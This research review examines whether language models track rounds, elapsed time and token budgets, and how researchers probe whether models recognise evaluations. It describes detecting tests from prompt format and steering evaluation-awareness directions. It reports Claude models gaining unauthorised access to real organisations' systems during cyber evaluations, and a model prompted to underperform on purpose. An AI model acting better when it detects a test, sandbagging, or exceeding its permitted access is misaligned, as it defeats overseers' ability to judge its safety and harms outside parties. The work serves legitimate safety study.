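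Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated in 56.9 percent of last rounds, down from at least 99 percent of first rounds. The approaching end may not have caused any of this decline. Affonso tested both Opus and Gemini 3 Pro against fixed strategies, some of which defect often or always, and Opus cooperated only 4.5 percent of the time after an opponent had defected. Its cooperation would therefore have fallen in a game of any length as more opponents defected. The change from round 9 to round 10 measures an end effect better than the change from round 1 to round 10.

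A sharp change in the last round is evidence that a model is tracking the rounds, but the lack of one is only weak evidence that it has lost count. Opus may have known that the game was ending and valued fairness more than the extra points, and its reasoning did mention fairness in the last round. GPT-5 Nano's results are even less informative, because it cooperated less than 2.7 percent of the time in every round and could hardly cooperate less at the end.

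A model's explanations can sometimes show whether it cooperates in a last round by preference or by mistake. *GPT in Game Theory Experiments*, a 2023 study, collected the reasons GPT gave for its moves in a known last round. One explanation for defecting was that "since there are no future rounds, there's no risk of retaliation". Some explanations for cooperating cited the risk of retaliation even though no rounds were left, which means the model had failed to apply the limit.

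A model may also react to the words "ten rounds" without keeping track of which round it is in. Teo (2026) tested this in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, using Qwen 2.5 models in a public goods game. Four players each receive 20 tokens per round and decide how many to put in a shared pot. Each token in the pot pays 0.4 tokens to every player, so the contributor loses 0.6 tokens but the group gains overall. People usually contribute about half of their tokens at first and less as the rounds pass.

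The models' contributions stayed flat or rose. They contributed more when the prompt described a game that might continue indefinitely than when it gave a fixed length, but they did not contribute less in the last round, even when the prompt identified it. Teo concludes that the models retrieve a style of play that fits the type of game rather than working backwards from its end. The results support at least the weaker claim that responding to a described limit is different from tracking one's distance from it. Qwen 2.5 is an old family, and Gemini 3 Pro's behaviour shows that the conclusion doesn't hold for all models.

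If the prompt hides the total number of rounds, a model may keep cooperating to the end because it cannot tell which round is last. Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, ran prisoner's dilemmas that always lasted 15 rounds, but the prompt gave only the number of the current round. Average cooperation stayed between 89 and 95 percent through round 15. The first version of their paper compared this with the prediction of backward induction. They later corrected the comparison because the models could not identify the last round from the current round number alone.

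A model may be able to guess when a game will end even if the prompt doesn't say. Published experiments often use ten rounds, so a model trained on descriptions of them might expect the game to end at round 10. A dip at round 10 of a 15-round game would suggest that the model was inferring this conventional length. Pechon-Elkins and Chun report averages over blocks of rounds, which could hide such a dip.

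A better test would vary the length of the game. *SODE* (Jung, Oh and colleagues, 2026), a framework for studying cooperation between agents, records the round τ in which each player first defects. It uses τ to look for cooperation that unravels over repeated matches, but τ could also help measure how a model tracks its progress through a game. If a researcher announces games of 6, 10 and 14 rounds and a model first defects in rounds 6, 10 and 14 respectively, it is responding to the distance from the end. If it first defects around the same round in every game, it is responding to the number of rounds played, or to something that builds up as the history grows.

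The most direct test is to show the model the same nine-round history twice, once with an announced length of 10 rounds and once with 20, and compare its next decision. The number of rounds played, the opponent's behaviour and almost every word of the prompt stay the same, so a different choice must come from the number of rounds left. The model would not need an internal counter to do this, because it can count the entries in the history when it chooses.

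### Clock time between and during messages

Rounds leave a record in the text, but minutes do not. A user may reply after ten seconds or ten days, and the model receives the same tokens either way. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World*, express the relation between text and time as

clock time = number of tokens × seconds per token

A model generates tokens at a fairly stable rate, so it could infer how long it had been writing from its token count if it had an estimate of its speed. The length of a user's message is a poor guide to the time it took, because a user can paste a page in a moment and may spend an hour on a short reply. Without timestamps, the context doesn't show how long the user was away.

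In their first experiment, Wang and colleagues showed six models pairs of responses and asked which had taken longer to generate. They told the models that a single model had written both responses at constant speed. The models were right in 67 to 92 percent of cases, and in 93 to 100 percent when they were also given the token counts. The researchers then added timestamps showing that the longer response had taken less time. With both the token counts and these timestamps, the smallest Qwen model's accuracy fell to 13 percent, while QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, was right 99 percent of the time.

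Wang and colleagues' experiment tests what models know about time more than whether they track their own elapsed time, though Wang and colleagues take the results as evidence that models can perceive the passage of time. The models compared two finished texts written by something else, and anyone who knows that longer texts take longer to write could do the same.

Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind*, studied decisions that depend on how long ago something happened. For example, if a user repeats a question after an hour, an agent should look up a share price again but not the radius of the Earth. The researchers wrote conversations for 76 scenarios, varied the delay before the last message, and asked people whether the agent should use a tool or answer directly. The score is the average of a model's accuracy on cases where people wanted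 a tool call and its accuracy on cases where they wanted a direct answer, so guessing gives 50 percent.

Without timestamps, the best of 18 models scored just above 55 percent. The input contained no information about the delay, so this result does not show a failure of tracking. With a timestamp on every message, no model scored above 65 percent, although models could now calculate the delay by subtraction. Most models used tools more often when given timestamps, whether or not people thought it necessary. The written reasoning of the Qwen3 models mentioned timestamps less than 4 percent of the time.

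The models also used tools more often in longer conversations, with or without timestamps. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the models treat the number of turns as a sign of how old their information is. If so, they are judging elapsed time by their position in the conversation. The two are usually correlated, but a user can send twenty messages in five minutes or two messages a month apart.

### Knowing that a date has passed and acting on it

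In the experiments on tool use, the models may have overlooked the time. *Can Agents Keep Up with Time?* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separated noticing the time from using it. In a typical conversation, a user books a medical check-up for 6 May, and the assistant keeps notes on how to prepare. The user returns on 5 June and asks how to plan the evening. The date of the check-up has passed, so advice to fast for it makes no sense. The agent had access to a clock, and only the date in the conversation changed.

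Four of the five models tested showed their reasoning. These four checked the clock in 157 of 168 responses when the prompt omitted the date, compared with 30 of 168 when it included the date, so they could detect when the date was missing. But in 92 responses a model checked the clock after the event had passed, and 42 of these still treated the event as upcoming.

The models' reasoning rules out a misread date as the explanation. Su and colleagues examined 346 responses written after the event, and in 342 of them the model stated in its reasoning that the date had passed. In 116 of those 342, the model's final answer still advised the user as if the event were yet to happen. Two models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, produced 111 of the 116, while DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash produced none.

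Changing how the information reached the models had a large effect:

| Information added | Responses treating the past event as upcoming, before and after the change |
|---|---|
| The current date in the prompt | 71 → 28, of 118 |
| A clock reading inserted before the answer | 73 → 32, of 124 |
| A statement that the event date has passed | 73 → 0, of 123 |

A longer absence did not make the mistake less common. With the clock reading inserted, it occurred in 18 of 93 responses after a 30-day absence and in 30 of the same 93 after 120 days. The mistake may have come from the saved notes, which included the user's earlier plan to rest "tonight" and continue preparing the next day. Some answers repeated that plan almost word for word.

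A probe for "the date has passed" could score almost perfectly on these responses because the models had just written that it had, yet a third of the responses would still give wrong advice. Someone who saw only the final answers would wrongly conclude that the models lacked knowledge of the date.

### Token and context budgets

An agent can also run out of tokens. Its reasoning counts toward the limit, so a model that thinks for too long about its next action may run out before taking it.

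Wang and colleagues built a game called BombRush around this trade-off. The model moves through a grid of 64 squares to find a bomb before it explodes. At each step it receives information about its surroundings, a signal indicating where the bomb is, and the number of seconds left. The countdown depends on how much the model writes, so 500 tokens of reasoning might use up five seconds. A version without a time limit replaces the bomb with a treasure.

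Llama-3.3-70B and QwQ-32B wrote less per step as time ran out, but kept a steady length in the control condition, where they looked for treasure. The control matters because the search might get easier near the goal with or without a time limit. Qwen-2.5-72B, which wrote little to begin with, hardly changed. A version of Llama trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning shortened its output after the first step in every condition, with a larger drop under time pressure.

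This shows that some models adjust to a budget when the prompt repeats it at every step, but not that they keep track of one, because the prompt always included the latest number. In another of the experiments, when users wrote that they needed an answer quickly, answers became 5 to 11 percent shorter on average, depending on the set of questions. This test has a similar weakness, because the word "quickly" may simply have prompted the models to be brief.

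To test for tracking, a researcher could state the budget and its rate of use only at the start. Asking the model later how much is left would test whether it can report the answer, and a probe could test whether its hidden states contain it. Both tests need to compare runs at the same token position with different budgets, to separate the remaining budget from the number of tokens used. For example, a model that has used 6,000 tokens has 2,000 left if the limit is 8,000, but 24,000 left if the limit is 30,000.

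How much remains of a context budget, the maximum amount of text that a model can process at once, is easier to infer in principle. The limit is usually the same in every run, so elapsed position determines what is left, as it does for a reinforcement-learning agent with a fixed time limit. But the model would have to represent its own limit and track its position accurately over many thousands of tokens, where the signal from the causal mask is very weak. Training would also have to encourage the model to track the remaining budget, which may not happen if training never penalizes running out of context.

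When a budget is measured in steps, an agent can track its progress from the transcript. Suppose an agent learns at the start that it has 20 tool calls and numbers them in its notes. A researcher could change "call 9" to "call 18" and leave everything else the same. If the agent starts wrapping up, it is relying on the written number. If it carries on as before, it may be counting the calls in the transcript or keeping a count in its hidden states. Removing some of the earlier calls would help show which.

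## How to test whether a model recognises an evaluation

A model's input may not specify whether the current run is a test, just as it may not specify how much time is left. Developers decide whether to release a model partly based on how it behaves in tests. If a model can tell a test from ordinary use and behaves better in the test, the results will make it look safer than it is.

Researchers test for evaluation awareness by asking the model whether a transcript comes from a test, by probing its activations for the difference between tests and real use, or by giving it the same request under different descriptions of the situation and comparing its behaviour.

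### Asking the model

In the simplest test, a researcher shows the model a transcript, asks how likely it is to come from an evaluation, and computes an AUROC from the answers. The Situational Awareness Dataset (SAD), a 2024 benchmark by Laine and colleagues, contains 400 prompts for a test of this kind. In one, the model reads a request for a lecture on a planning technique and has to say whether the request more likely comes from testing or deployment (ordinary use).

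*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested 37 open models of up to 32 billion parameters, counting different versions and reasoning modes separately, on 500 labelled chat transcripts from a collection by Needham and colleagues. The best model, Qwen3-14B, had an AUROC of 0.714, and 24 of the 37 did better than chance. On chat transcripts from the same collection, people scored 0.819, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.789 and GPT-4.1 0.760. Current models may do better than these older ones.

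Instruction tuning, which turns a text predictor into an assistant, mattered more than model size. It raised AUROC by 0.05 to 0.17 within a model family, while a tenfold increase in parameters added about 0.07. Letting the Qwen3 models reason before answering changed their scores by less than 0.015. Some of the gain from instruction tuning could simply come from the models getting better at answering questions.

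A weakness of this method is that the question itself brings up testing, as Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*. A model that answers correctly may not have thought about being tested while it was doing the task. Evaluators therefore also search models' written reasoning for unprompted remarks about being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) describes a case where an outside evaluator declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because such remarks were so common.

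A model can recognise a test without mentioning it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison of two frontier models by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI. When asked after each interaction whether it had been an evaluation, Claude Opus 4.6 identified 45.5 percent of evaluations, up from 12.5 percent for Opus 4.5. But the rate of spontaneous remarks about being tested fell from 11.0 percent for Opus 4.5 to 2.3 percent for Opus 4.6. Counting only those remarks would have suggested that the newer model was less aware of being tested.

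### Building a probe from paired prompts

A probe avoids the question altogether. Nguyen and colleagues built theirs for Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct by subtracting one average from another. Their most widely applicable probe came from 203 entries such as "Are you aware you're undergoing an LLM evaluation?", with "Yes" and "No" as the possible answers. They ran the model on versions that ended in each answer, took the hidden state h at the answer token, and computed

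v = (mean of h for "Yes") − (mean of h for "No")

The two versions share the question, the format and the length, so the subtraction cancels these out. Each answer was option A half of the time, which cancels the letter too. The researchers then scaled v to a standard length. The score of a new prompt with n tokens is the average of its hidden states' dot products with v:

score = (v·h₁ + v·h₂ + … + v·hₙ) / n

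A threshold, which they set using the SAD prompts, turns this score into a label of "test" or "deployment".

The probe had an AUROC of 0.816 on SAD at layer 23 of 80. Random directions scored 0.517, and classifiers that used only prompt length or the number of special characters scored just under 0.6. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the model represents the difference between evaluation and deployment.

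A second probe weakens this conclusion. They built it in the same way, but from true-or-false questions about general facts unrelated to testing, and it scored 0.795. Most of the first probe's success could therefore come from something less specific, such as the difference between a right and a wrong answer. They also chose each probe's best layer by its score on SAD, which makes the reported scores somewhat too high.

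Nguyen and colleagues then applied the first probe to four sets of prompts used to test models for deception. It labelled between 37 and 100 percent of each set as tests. If the probe is accurate, most of these tests look artificial to the model. But the ordinary requests it misclassified as tests included mathematics problems laid out like benchmark questions, so the probe may have been responding partly to the prompts' format.

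### Probes that track the format

Most benchmark questions have a rigid layout that most user requests lack. In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) separated format from purpose by giving Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct four groups of prompts. The first group contained standard benchmark questions, and the second contained real users' requests. For the third, a language model rewrote users' requests as benchmark questions, for example by adding four lettered options. The fourth contained opening lines from a benchmark of everyday dialogues, which look like casual conversation.

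Devbunova trained one probe in the usual way, on only benchmark questions and ordinary requests, and another on all four groups. The table shows how often each probe labelled the prompts as evaluations.

| Prompts | Usual probe | Probe trained on all four groups |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Opening lines from the dialogue benchmark | 0% | 100% |
| Users' requests | 0% | 0% |
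| Users' requests rewritten as benchmark questions | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The usual probe had learned to recognise the layout. Rewriting the users' requests in a formal, academic tone without changing their structure had almost no effect on the probe.

The probe's classifications were reasonable in one sense, since a person who received only a question with four lettered options would suspect a test. The 94.5 percent counts as error only because Devbunova labelled the prompts by where their content came from. But a probe that depends on layout will miss a test that looks like an ordinary conversation, and evaluators who want to catch deception try to write such tests.

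The second probe may have succeeded by learning the subjects typical of each source of prompts. All the deployment prompts, rewritten or not, came from one collection of user chats, all the evaluation prompts came from four benchmarks, and Devbunova tested the probe on new prompts from these same sources. The dialogue lines were also shorter than the rest. Training the probe on some sources and testing it on others would show whether it had learned anything more general.

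Nayan and colleagues asked their models to classify 5,733 prompts of these four types. The best AUROC was only 0.622, from Gemma 3 1B. Gemma 2 9B fell from 0.676 on the chat transcripts to 0.508, and Llama 3.1 8B from 0.644 to 0.491. Both labelled almost everything in benchmark format as a test, whatever its origin. Some of the drop may be unavoidable, because the opening line of a dialogue may not reveal its source.

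Nayan and colleagues argue that the models nevertheless contain a signal that persists when the prompt format changes. They rewrote the SAD prompts in several ways, and the accuracy of Gemma 2 9B's answers fell from 57.5 percent to as low as 33.8 percent. A probe trained on the original prompts still had an AUROC of at least 0.98 on the rewritten ones.

The rewrites that reduced Gemma's accuracy most began by telling the model that it was an AI undergoing testing. Gemma then labelled many more of the deployment prompts as tests, which the researchers scored as wrong, although it is a sensible response to that statement. The probe still separated the prompts by origin. Its scores may all have moved towards "test", but AUROC would not show this because it depends only on their order. A probe that measured the model's estimate of its own situation should respond when the model is told that it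 is in a test, so researchers should report the average probe score before and after adding such a statement, along with the AUROC.

### The distinction before instruction tuning

Heidari and colleagues looked for when in training the distinction between real use and evaluation appears. They used Olmo 3, an open family of models with published checkpoints from several stages of training. They built a probe from 16 pairs of short statements, such as "You are talking to a real user:" and "You are talking to an AI evaluator:". They took the hidden state at the last token of each statement and averaged the differences between the statements in each pair.

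In the base models, which had learned only to predict text, the probe could already separate user chats from the prompts of an honesty benchmark. Its performance improved considerably after supervised fine-tuning, the first stage of instruction tuning, and changed little after that. The probe directions from the three later stages were nearly identical, with cosine similarities of at least 0.998. Their similarity to the base model's direction was 0.72 in the 7B model and 0.83 in the 32B model.

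A base model has not yet learned to act as an assistant, so it is unlikely to represent that someone is testing it. Distinguishing exam questions from chat messages would still help it predict the next words, because different words tend to follow each. Later training could connect this knowledge about kinds of text to the model's own situation, but the probe results don't show that it does.

The findings suggest that instruction tuning partly teaches models to report a distinction they already make, though Nayan and colleagues' results for individual models are mixed. Instruction tuning improved transcript classification most in Gemma 2 9B, by 0.17, but the best probe's score on SAD for that model fell from 0.755 to 0.707. In Llama 3.1 8B, both measures improved.

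Heidari and colleagues also found an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer of each of six instruction-tuned or reasoning models from four families. At several other layers, especially in the Olmo models, the AUROC was below 0.5, so the probe ranked the prompts the wrong way round. A researcher who applied the probe at an arbitrary layer could therefore mistake tests for ordinary use.

### Comparing behaviour under matched framings

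Classification and probing don't show that a model behaves differently in a test. To measure differences in behaviour, Nayan and colleagues gave DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B 2,587 pairs of requests that differed only in whether they described the task as real or hypothetical. The hypothetical version reduced outright refusals from 16.5 to 10.7 percent. Compliance hardly changed, at 11.2 and 11.4 percent, because ambiguous answers replaced most of those refusals.

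Whether or not a model suspects an evaluation, it may discuss a harmful act more freely when the request is hypothetical, because nobody seems about to carry out the act.

In a second experiment, the researchers described the situation more directly. They gave 35 models 200 harmful requests, either unchanged or with an added sentence. On average, the models complied with 18.0 percent of the unchanged requests. Telling them that a grader would assess the response lowered this to 13.2 percent, and telling them that the situation was real lowered it to 12.2 percent.

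If models refused mainly because they recognised a test, telling them the situation was real should have raised compliance. That statement and the one about a grader both lowered it, so the models may have taken either one as a sign that the answer mattered. Researchers who tested only the statement about a grader would probably have reported the drop as evidence of evaluation awareness.

The scoring method also made a large difference. Of the 140 combinations of model and added sentence, 21 showed a statistically significant effect when a language model judged the answers, but only one did when a program searched them for keywords. To check for random variation, Nayan and colleagues ran the same harmless prompts twice, and the results differed by 0.14 percentage points on average.

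*Probe-Rewrite-Evaluate* (2025) replaces the added sentence with a full rewrite. A linear probe scores how realistic each test prompt looks, a rewriting step makes the prompt look more like ordinary use, and a separate model compares the answers to the original and rewritten prompts. On 371 role-playing prompts, rewriting raised the average probe score by 30 percent. Devbunova's results suggest that such a score could be misleading. If the probe tracks layout, a change in layout would raise the score even if the prompt still described an obviously artificial situation.

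Studies that edit a model's reasoning disagree about how much recognising an evaluation affects its behaviour. Donnelly and colleagues cite one study in which adding or removing remarks about being tested changed how often models took covert actions, and another in which such edits had little or no effect on open reasoning models.

### Steering, and the weak links between measures

Nguyen and colleagues tried to change behaviour by steering along their probe's direction. They told Llama-3.3-70B that it was being evaluated on dangerous knowledge and should get as many questions wrong as possible, and its accuracy fell from 58.6 to 15.6 percent. Steering recovered less than 5 percent of the lost accuracy, while adding a few sentences to the prompt saying the model was now deployed recovered 83 percent.

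Features from a sparse autoencoder recovered up to 25 percent. But a control feature for Japanese emoticons recovered about 22 percent, so most of this effect was probably not specific to testing. The prompt had also told the model that it was being tested and asked it to fail, so the model did not have to work out that it was in a test.

Nayan and colleagues had more success when they steered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at three layers at once. Pushing towards "evaluation" reduced its AUROC on the chat transcripts from 0.676 to 0.552, while a random vector of the same size gave 0.685. Steering in the opposite direction reduced AUROC to 0.601 with the learned vector and 0.608 with the random one. However, the learned vector lowered the share of test transcripts that the model labelled as tests from 79 to 52 percent, while the random one raised it to 85 percent.

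Steering towards "evaluation" also made the model comply with harmful requests more often, by 7.5 percentage points, and steering towards "deployment" reduced compliance by the same amount. People who worry about evaluation awareness expect the opposite. The result comes from one model and 200 requests, but it shows that researchers can't assume which way recognising a test will change behaviour.

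Heidari and colleagues found that steering towards "evaluation" made models more likely to mention being tested. On a scale from 0 to 3, the average score for such mentions rose by up to 0.2 in the larger Olmo model and 1.5 in Qwen3-8B. The vector came from contrasting statements with words such as "evaluator" on one side only, so it may simply have made those words more likely. Comparing steering with matched changes in word scores, as needed to address the last-layer objection to the progress vector, would be useful here too.

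Without steering, the probe's score hardly predicted which prompts would lead a model to mention being tested. The correlation never exceeded 0.19 in absolute value, and a random direction did at least as well in four of the six models. Mentions were also rare, with at least 93.9 percent of each model's responses containing none.

Nayan and colleagues compared six measures across their models and found a significant correlation in only one of 15 pairs. How well a model classified chat transcripts did not correlate significantly with how well it did when format and purpose varied separately (−0.18), or with how well a probe worked on its activations (−0.11). They conclude that evaluation awareness is several abilities rather than one. But with 32 to 36 models, a correlation has to be larger than about 0.35 to be significant, so the study could have missed moderate correlations. The probe measure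 is also noisy, because it uses each model's best layer, and the average over all layers was between 0.46 and 0.66.

In the only significant correlation, models that classified chat transcripts better were less affected by the framing of harmful requests (−0.79), and this held after the researchers controlled for model size. A model that understands its prompts better might do well on both measures without one causing the other.

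### Recognition that the model does not mention

A probe for unspoken recognition needs labels that show when the model recognised a test, and neither the source of the prompt nor asking the model afterwards provides them. To make a model supply these labels itself, Donnelly and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B on about 164,000 invented documents describing a family of models that add the symbol § to an answer whenever they believe they are being evaluated. They then trained it to stop writing about evaluations or the symbol in its reasoning.

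The trained model used § in 99.7 percent of its answers to one set of multiple-choice questions, 5.0 percent of those to a set of harmful requests and 14.8 percent of those to real users' messages. Telling the model in the prompt that it was being evaluated raised the rate for the harmful requests to 94.3 percent, while telling it that this was not an evaluation lowered the rate to below 1 percent on every dataset tested under this condition. Use of the symbol correlated with whether the original model had described the prompt as a test question (0.42), but not with whether it had suspected that the user was testing it (−0.09), so the symbol mostly marks questions that look like exam questions.

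Donnelly and colleagues then tried to predict the symbol before the model wrote it, using hidden states from 11 points in the episode. They built ten linear probes on the original model. They also used the Jacobian lens, which estimates which words a hidden state makes the model more likely to produce later, and compared words about evaluation with words about deployment. The table gives median AUROCs across four datasets for the best probe and the best version of the lens. The last column shows the 95th percentile for 12 neutral directions, a level that a direction unrelated to evaluation would rarely exceed.

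| Point in the episode | Best probe | Best lens | Neutral directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last token of the user's message | 0.508 | 0.496 | 0.645 |
| Token just before the reasoning | 0.661 | 0.717 | 0.692 |
| Start of the reasoning | 0.609 | 0.686 | 0.662 |
| A quarter of the way through | 0.516 | 0.531 | 0.551 |
| Halfway through | 0.519 | 0.501 | 0.559 |
| Three-quarters of the way through | 0.491 | 0.531 | 0.549 |
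| End of the reasoning | 0.575 | 0.545 | 0.561 |

The signal was strongest just before the reasoning began and had mostly disappeared a quarter of the way through. Even at its peak, the best probe scored below the level for neutral directions, and it exceeded that level only at the end of the reasoning, by a small margin. A third method, in which a second language model answers questions about the hidden state, reached its highest median, 0.632, also just before the reasoning.

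Scores varied widely between datasets, which the medians don't show. Just before the reasoning, the best probe scored 0.794 on real users' messages and 0.850 on a set of reasoning puzzles, but close to 0.5 on the other two datasets. The puzzle result means little, because every puzzle prompt began with either "Answer" or "Make", and that word alone predicted the symbol with an AUROC of 0.973. The highest median for any probe, 0.687, came from the first token of the user's message, before the model had read the request.

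Some scores recovered later in the episode. On users' messages, the best probe's score rose from 0.506 a quarter of the way through the reasoning to 0.677 at the end. On the puzzles, probes for recognising a test question scored about 0.70 late in the reasoning, and another probe reached 0.86 four tokens into the answer, although few cases remained by then. But on a dataset built to study evaluation awareness, the best probe's score fell to 0.384 three-quarters of the way through, so it ranked the prompts in the wrong order. Lampinen and colleagues found similar reversals during conversations.

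The model may still have the information even if the score is weak midway through the reasoning. It may store its judgement at the token before the reasoning and attend back to that token when it writes the answer, much as Claude 3.5 Haiku stores the line width only at line breaks. Replacing the hidden state at that token with one from a prompt that did not produce § would test this. If § then disappeared from the answer, the model would have been relying on what it stored there.

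### Mistaking real systems for a simulation

The opposite error is to treat real systems as part of a test, as several Claude models may have done in 2026. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how the models reached the internet during tests of their hacking ability and gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems. Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September. Infosecurity Magazine reported that Anthropic's first automated search, of 141,000 transcripts, had missed this case, and that a search of 481 million found no others.

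*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) explains that the models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had given them access. Anthropic has signed an agreement with METR, which evaluates AI models, for an independent investigation. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) distinguishes these incidents from one at the UK AI Security Institute, where testers had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access and the model took unauthorised actions online.

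The models in the four incidents were being evaluated, but the systems they broke into were real. A probe or question that covered only whether this was a test would have scored a model as correct even if it wrongly believed that its actions could not affect anyone outside the test. Donnelly and colleagues' model also responded differently to statements about deployment and evaluation. On multiple-choice questions, telling it that it was deployed left the rate of § at 98.3 percent, while telling it that it was not being evaluated reduced the rate to 0.1 percent. Tests of situational awareness should therefore treat whether the model is being evaluated and whether its actions have real effects as separate questions.

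Researchers also need to follow the model through the whole run. An agent may start with good reason to treat its environment as simulated, then encounter evidence against this many steps later. A researcher could run the same task twice in a closed environment, opening both runs with the statement that everything is simulated, and plant signs of real users and live systems halfway through one of them. If the agent becomes more cautious only in that run, it is updating its assessment of its surroundings. If it behaves the same way in both, probes before and after the planted signs could help show whether it missed them or detected them and carried on.

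## How to test whether phase tracking contributes to situational awareness

A model that can tell when a conversation is closing may also be able to tell that it is in a test, but nobody knows whether the first ability helps with the second. Three hypotheses cover most of the possibilities:

- **Separate signals.** The model tracks phase and recognises tests using different information, and neither affects the other.
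- **Phase as a cue.** The model has learned that tests tend to be short and to start without history, so being early in an episode makes it more inclined to suspect a test.
- **Shared representation.** The model has a single representation of its own situation, and both judgements draw on it.

Researchers can tell the phase signal and the evaluation signal apart by changing one inside the model and measuring the other. The evaluation signal is whatever part of the hidden state distinguishes tests from real use.

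| Hypothesis | After a change to the phase signal | After a change to the evaluation signal |
|---|---|---|
| Separate signals | Test recognition stays the same | Phase stays the same |
| Phase as a cue | Test recognition changes | Phase stays the same |
| Shared representation | Test recognition changes | Phase changes |

The measure of phase in the last column should be something the text so far already establishes, such as whether the user has only just stated the task or the work is under way. Estimated remaining length is a poor measure here because a model that has learned that tests are short should predict an earlier end once it classifies the episode as a test, so the estimate would change under the cue hypothesis too.

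### The case for each hypothesis

Tracking phase helps a model predict words in almost any text, while distinguishing an exam question from a user's message helps only in some. Training could easily produce unrelated mechanisms for the two. Nayan and colleagues found that even measures that all concern testing barely correlate across models, so there is little reason to expect phase tracking to correlate with them.

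The cues that models mention also have little to do with phase. *It's hard to make scheming evals look realistic for LLMs*, a post about a benchmark of scheming by AI agents, lists the ten reasons that Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave most often for judging a scenario to be a test. The most common were contradictory instructions, at 97 percent, and explicit threats to the AI, at 89 percent. Neither prompt length nor the lack of earlier turns is on the list, though a model may use cues that it doesn't mention.

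Content also matters in automated audits. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) used Petri, a tool in which one language model tests another in simulated situations. They showed a judge an audit next to a real transcript and measured how often the judge picked the audit as the real one. Giving the auditor real system prompts, tool definitions and codebases raised this rate from 4.6 to 32.8 percent.

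The cue hypothesis is based on how people build tests. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) reports that researchers mostly evaluated earlier language models on single-turn tasks because those models could not handle long conversations. The pattern persists in newer collections such as *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), which contains 413 test transcripts and 333 real ones. About 76 percent of the tests were chats, mostly short questions and answers, compared with 56 percent of the real transcripts, which included a larger share of coding sessions. A model exposed to many tests of this kind could learn to treat an empty history as a sign that it is being tested.

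An episode's phase can't be the only sign of a test, because models sometimes recognise one very late. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 saw through an AI test, cracked the encryption* describes a web-search benchmark on which the model worked out in two of 1,266 tasks that it was being evaluated. It had first run a search that processed around 30 million tokens.

The argument for a shared representation is that an assistant has to combine who is asking, what they want and how far the work has come to choose a reply, so one representation of the whole interaction would be efficient. Instruction tuning improves a model's recognition of tests, and it also trains the model to take part in conversations and finish its answers. There is some evidence that one direction can affect several judgements. When Nayan and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct towards "evaluation", the steering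 changed its compliance with harmful requests and also made it label every deployment prompt in the SAD benchmark as a test. But these judgements all concern testing, and two abilities can improve in the same stage of training without sharing a representation.

Researchers do not yet seem to have tested the link between phase tracking and situational awareness directly, by changing an episode's phase and measuring whether the model recognises that it is being tested. *It's hard to make scheming evals look realistic for LLMs* comes closest, but it did not vary phase. Added documents and irrelevant chatter lengthened its prompts from 2,000–3,000 tokens to 8,000–12,000, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's estimated probability of a test fell only from 0.90–0.98 to 0.80–0.90. Length may have contributed nothing to this drop, because the rewriting also softened the dilemmas, added a change of goals and made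 the style less formal.

### How length alone can mislead

Suppose that test transcripts average 300 tokens with a standard deviation of 200, that real ones average 900 with a standard deviation of 400, and that both lengths follow normal distributions. A classifier that reads only length will call the shorter of two transcripts the test. The difference in length between a random real transcript and a random test has a mean of 600 and a standard deviation of √(200² + 400²), or about 447. The classifier is right whenever this difference is positive, so

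AUROC = Φ(600 / 447) = Φ(1.34) ≈ 0.91

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. The result is approximate, since normal distributions allow a few negative lengths. A classifier that knows nothing about testing would thus outscore most of the probes that researchers have offered as evidence of evaluation awareness. With the same spreads, a gap of only 100 tokens gives 0.59, close to the 0.584 that Nguyen and colleagues measured for prompt length on SAD.

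The same figures show why a model might sensibly use length itself as a cue, even though length can also be a confound for the researcher. At token 600 the episode's final length isn't available to the model, but the model can use the fact that the episode hasn't ended. About 7 percent of the tests and 77 percent of the real episodes get that far. If the two are equally common at the start, an episode still running at token 600 has only about an 8 percent chance of being a test.

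Whether tests are longer or shorter than user conversations depends on which text one measures. Before Devbunova matched their lengths, the benchmark questions had a median of 248 characters and the users' opening messages a median of 113. A test's first message may be longer than a user's even if the whole test is shorter than the whole conversation, so a probe that learned one of these patterns could fail on data with the other, or even mislabel tests as user conversations and vice versa.

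### A proposed factorial experiment

No one has run the design proposed here. It crosses context with format, as Devbunova did, and adds phase and length.

| Factor | Levels |
|---|---|
| Context | Task from a test, task from a real user |
| Format | Benchmark layout, ordinary chat |
| Phase | Opening, middle, closing |
| Length at the point of measurement | 500 tokens, 4,000 tokens |

Crossing these factors gives 2 × 2 × 3 × 2 = 24 cells, and with 50 episodes per cell there are 1,200 episodes in total. The researcher would start with 50 tasks from tests and 50 from real users, then write each task in all 12 combinations of format, phase and length, so that the topic stays the same when the phase changes.

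In an opening, the user has just stated the task; in the middle, part of the work is done; and in a closing, the user has accepted the finished answer. Some combinations of phase and length take effort to construct. An opening at 4,000 tokens needs a long document before the request, and a closing at 500 tokens needs a task that takes only two or three short exchanges. Every episode ends with the same neutral message, such as "One moment, please," and the researcher reads the hidden states there, so the wording of the current message can't reveal the phase.

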